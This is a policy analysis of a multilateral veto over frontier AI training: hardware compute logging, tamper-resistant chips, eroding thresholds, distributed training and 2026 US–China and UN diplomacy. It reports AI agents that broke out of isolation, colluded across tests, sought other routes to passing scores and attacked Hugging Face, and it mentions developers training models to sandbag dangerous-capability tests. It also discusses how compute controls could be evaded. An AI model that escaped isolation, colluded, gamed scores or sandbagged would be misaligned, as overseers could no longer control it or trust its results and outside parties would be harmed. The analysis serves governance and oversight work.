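A limit on each chip doesn't show whether 200,000 chips are training one model or doing thousands of small jobs. Petrie and Aarne would solve this by attaching a log to the data that passes between chips. Every chip starts with an identity number and an operation count of zero. When it sends data, it also sends a list of every chip whose work could have affected that data, with each chip's operation count. The receiving chip adds any new entries to its own list, and where both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

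Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and passes it back. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, much less than the data AI chips typically exchange.

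A company might also disguise one large run as several small ones by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, chips could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had examined it or if it was several months old. With a three-month wait and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a company would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by splitting up the run. The rule would also burden honest developers, who would need an auditor before they could train on large amounts of recent data.

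### Parts made by rivals

Chinese and American officials have little reason to trust security processors made in each other's countries. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the processors together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a hidden weakness harder to insert.

If the two sides can't cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every AI chip would come with both. The chip would run only while the two processors produced the same output, so a secret weakness in one would be useless by itself. Each side could also make its own enclosure, with one nested inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate the duplication if it raised the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

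If a chip contains a processor made by each side and stops whenever the processors disagree, either side could hide a deliberate fault in its processor and use it to switch off the other's chips. That would give it a veto over all computing on those chips, including work that needs no licence. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors that decide by majority, but this removes the problem only if the third manufacturer is independent of both sides.

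Inspectors would also have to watch production. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices, which gives them a 63% chance of finding at least one faulty device if there are 1,000. They would almost certainly catch a government that tried to produce 20,000 faulty chips for a secret training run. But one compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and it would have a 99.9% chance of escaping the test.

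### What exists and how long the rest might take

The signature check in a joint lock takes only a few lines of code. The hard part is attaching it to an AI chip so that the owner can't bypass it.

| Part | In use | Shown in a prototype or test | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Divided control of the internet's root key | None | Several governments licensing a training run |
| Measuring compute | Operation counters on the H100 | A flexHEG prototype that measures power use | Secure counting across many chips |
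| Stopping a chip | Licences for extra features on Intel processors | None | AI chips that stop when a joint licence ends |
| Physical protection | Sealed modules for cryptographic keys | An enclosure that detects metal probes by radio | Enclosures that disable an AI chip, and nested ones from rival blocs |
| Confidential checks | Protected areas on AI chips for private data | Tests that hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer | Automatic checks of an entire frontier training run |

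Ansari's 2026 ratings show the same gap. Inspections and export controls are ready now, while chip registries and software that checks a chip's location need engineering but no new science. FlexHEG, secure counting on the chip and hardware off switches need research and development. Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative. These are one person's ratings, based on published work, and Ansari notes that secret projects in governments or chip companies may be further ahead.

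Ansari also compares flexHEG with two other ways to count operations. One uses the counters already in Nvidia's chips, which would be cheapest but weakest, because Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than cheating. The other, Petrie's design, spreads about 10,000 tiny locks across the chip, each of which disables a piece of essential circuitry when its allowance runs out. Together, the locks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but each is exposed and too small to have much defence of its own. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties.

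Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside project, costing $10 million to $100 million, could produce a working flexHEG system for leading AI chips. Their figures for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, mostly for the processor and for software that describes and checks what the chips compute. If the parts fit easily into existing data centres, deployment could take two to four years. If chip makers had to build them into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older ones in frontier development. A manufacturer that began in October 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

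These estimates come from people who want the system built, and they have little experience with real hardware to draw on. Ansari cites another estimate, of 18 months to four years for development and four more for wide adoption, but Aarne was its lead author too. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that a team could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or the design with thousands of small locks, or tested either against physical attack.

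### Checks that need no new chips

Governments could start by sending inspectors to count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines, with inspections of a random selection of each. The register would include the machines because a hidden factory could use them to make unregistered chips.

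Between visits, response times could help to prove where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Governments could find out what the chips are doing through compute accounting, in which the company logs all its jobs and inspectors check that the logs are true and cover nearly all of the chips' time. If 3% of the time on 200,000 chips were unexplained, the company could hide a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. If 5% were unexplained, a hidden run could pass the threshold in less than eight months.

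Inspectors can check a log by repeating some of the logged work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". A less intrusive method is to guess what chips are doing from their power consumption and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers had not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

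Limits on network connections may be more robust because they slow large training runs without having to recognise them. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. An outside link of ten megabytes per second could carry about two million words of text per second, enough for the group to serve customers. But sending one full update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than two days, and training normally needs thousands of updates. Training methods that exchange less data weaken this limit.

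Such a limit could also serve as a crude start switch. Inspectors from several governments could each put a seal on the connections between groups, and a large run would have to wait until every inspector had removed theirs. But seals only make tampering detectable, so a government that expected no serious punishment could cut them and begin the run.

### Chips already sold

A lock in new chips would not restrict the chips that companies already own. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, unlocked chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and a tenth after about 33 months. But the number of unlocked chips would fall only as they broke or their owners scrapped them, and 200,000 of them could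 still complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. Owners would then send some of the chips back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find the great majority of chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most AI chips in large data centres. They don't expect it to find every chip or to prove that no government has a secret data centre.

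Some parts are easier to retrofit than others. A technician can replace a network card or fit a seal, and a manufacturer can send out new firmware, the basic software that runs a chip. But added parts are easier to disconnect than parts inside the chip, and firmware can only use the protections already built into the chip. Until old chips are replaced, a veto would therefore constrain a country with mostly new chips more than one with a large stock of old ones.

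Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without locks. The locks would not prevent this, but other governments might have warning, since a factory takes time to produce enough chips for a frontier run.

### What the veto holders would get to see

Any joint review has to balance the governments' need for information against the company's need to protect its trade secrets. FlexHEG is meant to make this easier by letting governments check a claim without seeing the evidence behind it.

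In Petrie and colleagues' design, guarantee processors issue signed receipts for the work they observe. For example, three chips might each record their contribution to a result. Another receipt gives the total, and the one that leaves the data centre shows only that this total was below the agreed limit. A similar method works for tests. The developer's model and the examiner's questions both go into a protected processor, and only the score comes out. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

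These methods need a claim that a computer can check, such as how many operations were run. Nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check it. A processor also can't tell whether someone searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them.

For questions that need human judgement, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a government's representative could read detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. That would protect a huge dataset, but a good engineer could remember the key idea behind a training method. An AI inspector that reported only its conclusion might leak less, but all the governments and the company would have to trust it.

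Petrie and Aarne also consider giving regulators the logs after a delay, once the methods in them are no longer new. Delayed logs would help regulators investigate an accident or an old violation, but a government deciding whether to renew a thirty-day licence needs the information without delay.

Test scores can inform the renewals, because by then there is a partly trained model to test. But a developer might train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think guarantee processors could plausibly verify that no such training had happened, but that doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would be very difficult.

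## What counts as a large use of compute

A veto over large runs helps only if the large runs are the dangerous ones. Even a perfectly enforced veto would stop the wrong computations if a small run could produce a dangerous model, or if most of the danger came from what a company did with a model after initial training.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold.

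The lowest of these estimates comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result: the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, usually rounded to 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a much wider interval from updated data, 1.5 to 64 times per year. The 2024 study covers only pre-training.

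*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a main estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 per year, with results for different model families ranging from 2 to 50. As a check, the paper also looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. This gave a median factor of about 10 per year, but single results ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

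The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach a given test score. Across scores, that amount fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average factor of about 60, though the factors for single scores ranged from 2 to 30,000. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

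One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. But the reader also thought 3 was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's post gives a guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

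Suppose that 10²⁶ FLOP is just enough to train a dangerous model today. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need in two years, and how many chips like the H100, running at half speed, could train it in 116 days.

| Less compute needed each year | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 10²⁶ | 20,000 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
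| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 560 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10²³ | 78 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10²² | 6 |

Inspectors would still be looking for a small data centre at the lowest rate, but for something that fits in a large room at the median MIRI rate.

A veto might slow this down. Some of the fastest gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the veto holders block the larger model's training, nobody can distill it, though developers can still distill models that already exist.

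Many efficiency gains also seem to appear only in large runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help equally at any scale contributed only 2.6. If so, a developer limited to small runs would benefit much less from new methods than the table implies. However, Epoch AI warns that the most direct evidence for this dependence on scale comes from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

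### Why lowering the threshold is costly

If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency improves sixfold each year, in two years a company could legally train a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. That is more than the 10²⁷ FLOP run that needed four signatures in the first section. So the holders have to lower the threshold, and *The Closing Window* adds that they must then monitor smaller clusters too.

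A lower threshold covers more developers. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold per year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues while the threshold falls by a factor of 3 per year, the ratio of the largest run to the threshold will grow about 15-fold per year. In two years, a threshold that only the largest run reaches today would be about 225 times smaller than the largest run, and every developer with a run between the two would need permission.

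Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a given model from $100 million to less than $7 million in two years, which many more companies and some universities could afford.

More applications mean more mistakes. With the 20% error rate assumed earlier, a four-of-five rule blocks about 26% of safe runs. It would block two or three a year if companies submitted ten safe applications, and about 52 if they submitted 200. The error rate would probably rise too, since the same experts would have less time for each application. The holders could approve familiar kinds of run in bulk, but for those runs the veto would become an ordinary licence with standard conditions.

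Published designs disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield would raise it, while the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would lower it. Raising it makes sense if the main danger is always the most capable new model, perhaps because defenders can use better AI than attackers can. But if some abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, stay dangerous however good everyone else's AI becomes, it makes sense to lower it. A single threshold can't rise to address the first danger and fall to address the second.

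There is little agreement on the threshold for restricting training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Their thresholds for banning training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The regime could lower the threshold automatically, for example by a factor of 3 each year, so that no single veto holder could block a reduction. If efficiency actually improved by a factor of 10 each year, the threshold would still be about 11 times too high after two years.

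Another option is to count effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some agreed date. But whether a run needs permission would then depend on a disputed multiplier. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after that date would count as 9 × 10²⁵, just below the original threshold. If efficiency grows 16-fold each year, the same run would count as 2.6 × 10²⁷, far above it. A developer would argue for the lower figure and its rivals for the higher one.

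### Reinforcement learning after the main run

A veto at the start of pre-training comes before reinforcement learning, which now gives models many of their abilities. Companies can continue reinforcement learning for months on a model they already have.

Outsiders know little about how much compute this takes, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data to work out a trend. It cites estimates that a single post-training improvement usually raises performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. For early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about 10 times more training compute. A developer could therefore pre-train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP without permission and then give it roughly the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

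Of the four proposals for which *How to Catch a GPU* gives figures, only the MIRI draft treaty sets a numerical limit on post-training. A regime could instead count every operation that contributed to a model's weights, including work on earlier versions. A company that improved a model a little each month would then eventually need permission, even if no monthly run was large. The veto holders would have to decide whether the company could keep using the previous version while it waited.

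### Inference and the difficulty of watching it

A company can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute for inference, for example by letting the model reason longer or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the developer compensates with more inference. None of the legal thresholds the paper surveys counts inference compute.

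*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the weighted logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute gets the same total if it uses a hundred times as much for inference. The total is a better measure of what a system can do, but reviewers cannot calculate it before a run, because customers decide later how much inference to pay for.

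Reviewing inference as it happens is much harder than reviewing training. A training run is one long job for one identifiable company, while inference consists of huge numbers of short requests, many of them sent by other software. Monitoring those requests also exposes what individual people ask. The company running a model may not be the one that trained it, and a third company may have modified it.

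*The Closing Window* notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Its plan for restraint therefore focuses on preventing dangerous models from being built, since governments would otherwise have to watch even small clusters. It adds that a country can never fully prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model.

The veto holders could review the service instead of individual requests. A cloud company would apply to run a model at a certain scale, check the identity of its largest customers, and apply again if the scale or purpose changed. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But it rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and a multilateral veto most needs to restrain such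 states.

### Training spread over several sites

A large training run is easier to veto if it needs a single large building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines two kinds of training that don't need one. In distributed training, one developer coordinates data centres in different places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet and nobody is in charge.

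Both have become practical because new methods reduce how often the chips must exchange data, sometimes by a factor of 500. In one decentralised run, the participants synchronised their copies of the model only once every 38 minutes.

Kryś and colleagues conclude that a developer could divide a run among cloud providers so that each part stayed below the reporting threshold, and that the providers would have to share information to notice. They also conclude that fully decentralised training would have no central point at which a government could stop it, although nobody had achieved this when they wrote. They add that more people could build strong models, which they consider both dangerous and useful as a check on concentrated power.

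They still think compute matters. Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the companies with the most chips should stay ahead and can also adopt any useful new method. Export controls on chips therefore remain relevant.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the cost of evading registration. A developer using only clusters too small to need registration under the strictest proposal could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million of hardware and 10²⁶ FLOP with about $3.8 billion. The larger run would be so inefficient that its model would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a normal data centre.

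These figures rely on a lot of extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If they are roughly right, evading a threshold by spreading out a run is cheap when the threshold is low and very expensive when it is high, so the holders make evasion easier each time they lower the threshold. Rahman thinks the best countermeasures are registers of chips, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and rewards for whistleblowers. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help much.

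Mueller, the strongest sceptic Ansari cites, thinks governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari himself warns that large training runs might stop being physically detectable within a decade, though frontier models are still cheaper to train in large data centres.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a useful test case for a veto because nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack, and the company did not plan to release the model it was testing.

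The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. Agents from separate tests worked together, so a compute threshold applied to each test separately would not have captured the size of the joint effort.

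OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Veto holders who judged by size would probably have seen an application to pre-train the main model as ordinary. Refusing it would have prevented the attack, but they would have had no particular reason to refuse.

The behaviour grew during reinforcement learning in May and June. Reviewers would have seen little of it at the start of that stage, but they could have asked how OpenAI would keep the agents apart and monitor them. A renewal in June would have been more useful, because an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much that communication mattered. Five governments might not have received the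 warning either if it didn't reach those leaders.

The best opportunity to intervene came just before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the tests, and OpenAI says its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, the company took a compromised system offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day. The breach of Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

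If restarting the tests had required outside permission, somebody without a stake in finishing them would have had to ask what went wrong. That person could have insisted on monitors that read the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This probably overstates how well the monitors work, since OpenAI improved them after studying what the agents had done.

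An outside review would have taken longer than two days, though. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over about two and a half weeks, and had to read the records with AI agents that were often unreliable. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A company that expects to lose months whenever it reports a problem has a reason not to report it. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in.

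A vote among governments would have been far too slow to stop the attack once it had begun. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the breach ended. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. A veto regime should probably let anyone monitoring an activity, including on-site inspectors, stop it, and require several signatures only to restart it.

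### Other ways to decide who needs permission

The incident suggests looking for triggers that would cover a test or a deployment as well as a training run. The table compares five.

| Trigger | Can holders know it in advance? | What it misses | Would it have covered the July tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Yes, from the plan | Efficient models and everything after training | No, only the model's training |
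| Inference volume | Only roughly | A few agents doing something dangerous | Unclear, since OpenAI has not published the amount |
| Size of the chip cluster | Yes, from a register | Training spread over small clusters | Yes, along with all other work in the data centre |
| Capabilities | No, only for a model that already exists | Abilities that tests fail to find | Yes, if the rule applied to internal use |
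| Company size | Yes, from accounts | Small firms, thieves and secret state projects | Yes |

Inference volume is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT probably has close to a billion weekly users, so a threshold low enough to catch 1,200 agents would almost certainly catch popular services first. An inference threshold would make more sense for very large deployments, where the worry is what millions of copies could do together.

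A company can't avoid a threshold on cluster size by calling its training something else. Two proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate clusters above 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly 100 or 1,000 H100 chips, and ban clusters a hundred times faster than that. But the threshold covers everything the chips do, so the veto holders would need to exempt most ordinary work or end up deciding what cloud companies can run.

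A trigger based on company size could use annual spending on AI research. It would cover internal tests and repeated post-training without anyone having to add up FLOP. It would also burden large companies' harmless projects, and these companies could move risky projects to smaller partners.

A model's capabilities are the measure closest to what the veto holders care about. OpenAI's new rules already use capability as a threshold, requiring monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since test results come too late to decide whether a training run may start, the run's size could determine who has to apply. The results could then be used to decide what the company may do next, including whether it may run the finished model with fewer safeguards for a test.

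### What reviewers need to know before a run

Before training, the best evidence usually comes from smaller or earlier models. Reviewers could ask the developer to train small versions with the same methods and predict the full model's test scores, with a range for each. They shouldn't trust these predictions too much, because results can change with scale. According to Epoch AI, many methods look good in small runs and fail in large ones, and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became important at the scale of GPT-4. A dangerous ability could likewise appear in the full model after being absent from every small version.

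The application has to say what the developer will do if the prediction is wrong. It should cover the whole process, including which existing models the new one builds on, how much reinforcement learning will follow, and what went wrong in earlier runs. For the reinforcement learning, reviewers would want to know which tools the agents can use, how many will run at once, whether they can reach the internet or each other, and what they should do when a task is impossible. They would also need the names of the people who can stop the run, and proof that the monitors work.

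The holders could then approve a run in parts. For the run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the first section, the first licence might end at 10²⁶ FLOP instead of after thirty days. The company would have to test the partly trained model and explain any score outside the predicted range before asking for signatures again.

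## What governments and companies have done so far

Five governments can review such an application only if each agrees to let the others stop its companies, and none has done so. Governments and companies took smaller steps in 2026. The steps that required them to give something up are better evidence of what they might accept than the statements they signed.

### Who has the chips

The United States and China could decide between them whether a veto works, because they hold most of the world's AI compute. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5% in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

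The table gives their count for October 2025 in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column shows how long each would take to complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run from the first section using all its chips at half speed.

| Location | H100 equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 21 days |
| China | 231,000 | 100 days |
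| The other six G7 countries together | 79,000 | 293 days |

The memo takes its shares from Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, which can't include undiscovered clusters. The count is also a year old, and no country could realistically put all its chips into one run. The proportions are therefore more useful than the totals.

If neither the United States nor China joined, a veto could cover at most a tenth of the world's AI compute. Developers in member countries would wait for permission while the largest projects continued elsewhere. If only China did not join, the veto could cover most of the world's AI compute, but every refusal would help China catch up.

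A few smaller countries have leverage that doesn't depend on owning many chips. Belfield's chip agreement relies on five suppliers, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment mainly to China, largely at American urging. If they threatened to restrict sales to the United States, they would confront an ally that helps defend them, and the restrictions would not affect chips that American companies already own.

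China also has leverage because it supplies minerals that the electronics industry needs. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts how, in late 2025, the United States began to apply its export limits to firms owned by blacklisted companies, and a month later China put broad controls on its rare earths. Both governments then suspended these measures. Each country can therefore make the other back down in a trade dispute, but neither has shown that it could do so when the other expects a decisive military advantage.

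Middle-sized economies could gain leverage by building more computing capacity. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Together they would have over twice as many chips as the company in the first section. Abecassis and colleagues want such countries to pool their computing power and develop frontier models together. They argue that countries without frontier models must either depend on foreign suppliers, who could cut them off, or do without and fall behind.

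A veto solves neither problem, because blocking somebody else's model doesn't give a country its own. These governments may therefore value a veto mostly for what they can get in exchange for their approval, such as guaranteed access to the finished model.

### Europe's power over its own market

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also restrict sales of the model in the European Union or have it withdrawn.

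This power applies to the sale of a model, while a veto over training would apply before the model existed. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before continuing. So the Commission's refusal, like the allies' vote on deployment in Forethought's design, may come after someone has stolen the model or started using it. The developer can also keep selling the model outside the EU.

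The Commission's leverage over a company therefore depends on how much the company earns in Europe. Losing the European market would hurt a company that relies on subscription revenue. A company that expected its next model to automate AI research might accept that loss, and a Chinese military laboratory with no European customers would lose nothing.

The Commission's power shows that governments can share a veto. Twenty-seven countries have let it keep a product out of all their markets, even if some of them would have allowed it. But they built this arrangement over decades, in a union with its own courts and budget. Hardly any of the frontier AI companies the Commission restrains are European, and governments agree much more easily to joint control over other countries' products than over their own.

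### The call led by Finland and Norway

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland published it. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

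In the third demand, which comes closest to a veto, the leaders ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The states could then decide to act together, but the text gives them no right to refuse a training run. They would also meet only after training had begun, because capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained.

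Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but it cannot veto a country's plans to build a reactor.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. Russia did not sign either, so the first list of signatories includes no permanent member of the Security Council. Of the five main supplier countries in the chip industry, only the Netherlands signed. Only four of the nine founding countries in Forethought's design for an international project signed: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

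The call stayed open to new signatories. It was not binding, set no thresholds, and created no agency. Signing it required very little of a government, especially one with no frontier developer to restrain, so the list of signatories is weak evidence that even they would submit to a veto.

Besides signing, Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, as Nordic Defence Sector reported in *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Those countries could prepare common tests or a shared team of inspectors, which a larger regime might later use.

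### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have moved faster in direct talks than through the UN, though towards a measure much more limited than a veto. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

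Five days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except for the name. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because President Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

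Bessent planned to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the direct channel. Sharing test methods would help any future veto holders agree on what a model's score meant.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition between the countries would not affect this, according to a Reuters report republished as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But neither government mentioned the agreement in any written statement it released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control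 of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

Even if both countries keep this promise, it restricts very little of what a compute veto would cover. A government can keep an officer in the chain of command and still train whatever models it likes. Neither country gave the other a right to check compliance, and governments would find that right the hardest part of a veto regime to accept.

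To set up the hotline, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

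A veto regime would need the same reporting rules and a similar agreement on thresholds, so the hotline could be a useful first step. But a veto could require a government to give up a project it still wants, whereas reporting an accident only requires it to admit what has already happened.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Dealings between the two countries' militaries are consistent with this. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that military officials held talks in Washington and Shanghai in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished at the start of December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.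 Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

American and Chinese experts have jointly proposed an inspection body. The proposal suggests that people on both sides can agree on what to check. It is much weaker evidence that their governments would agree, since the governments would have to open their data centres to a rival.

### Why neither would give the other a veto

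A multilateral veto would require the United States to give up some of its lead in AI. Bessent told reporters that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a Chinese veto would slow American defences as well as American companies. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States did not want to strangle China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Letting China veto American training runs would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

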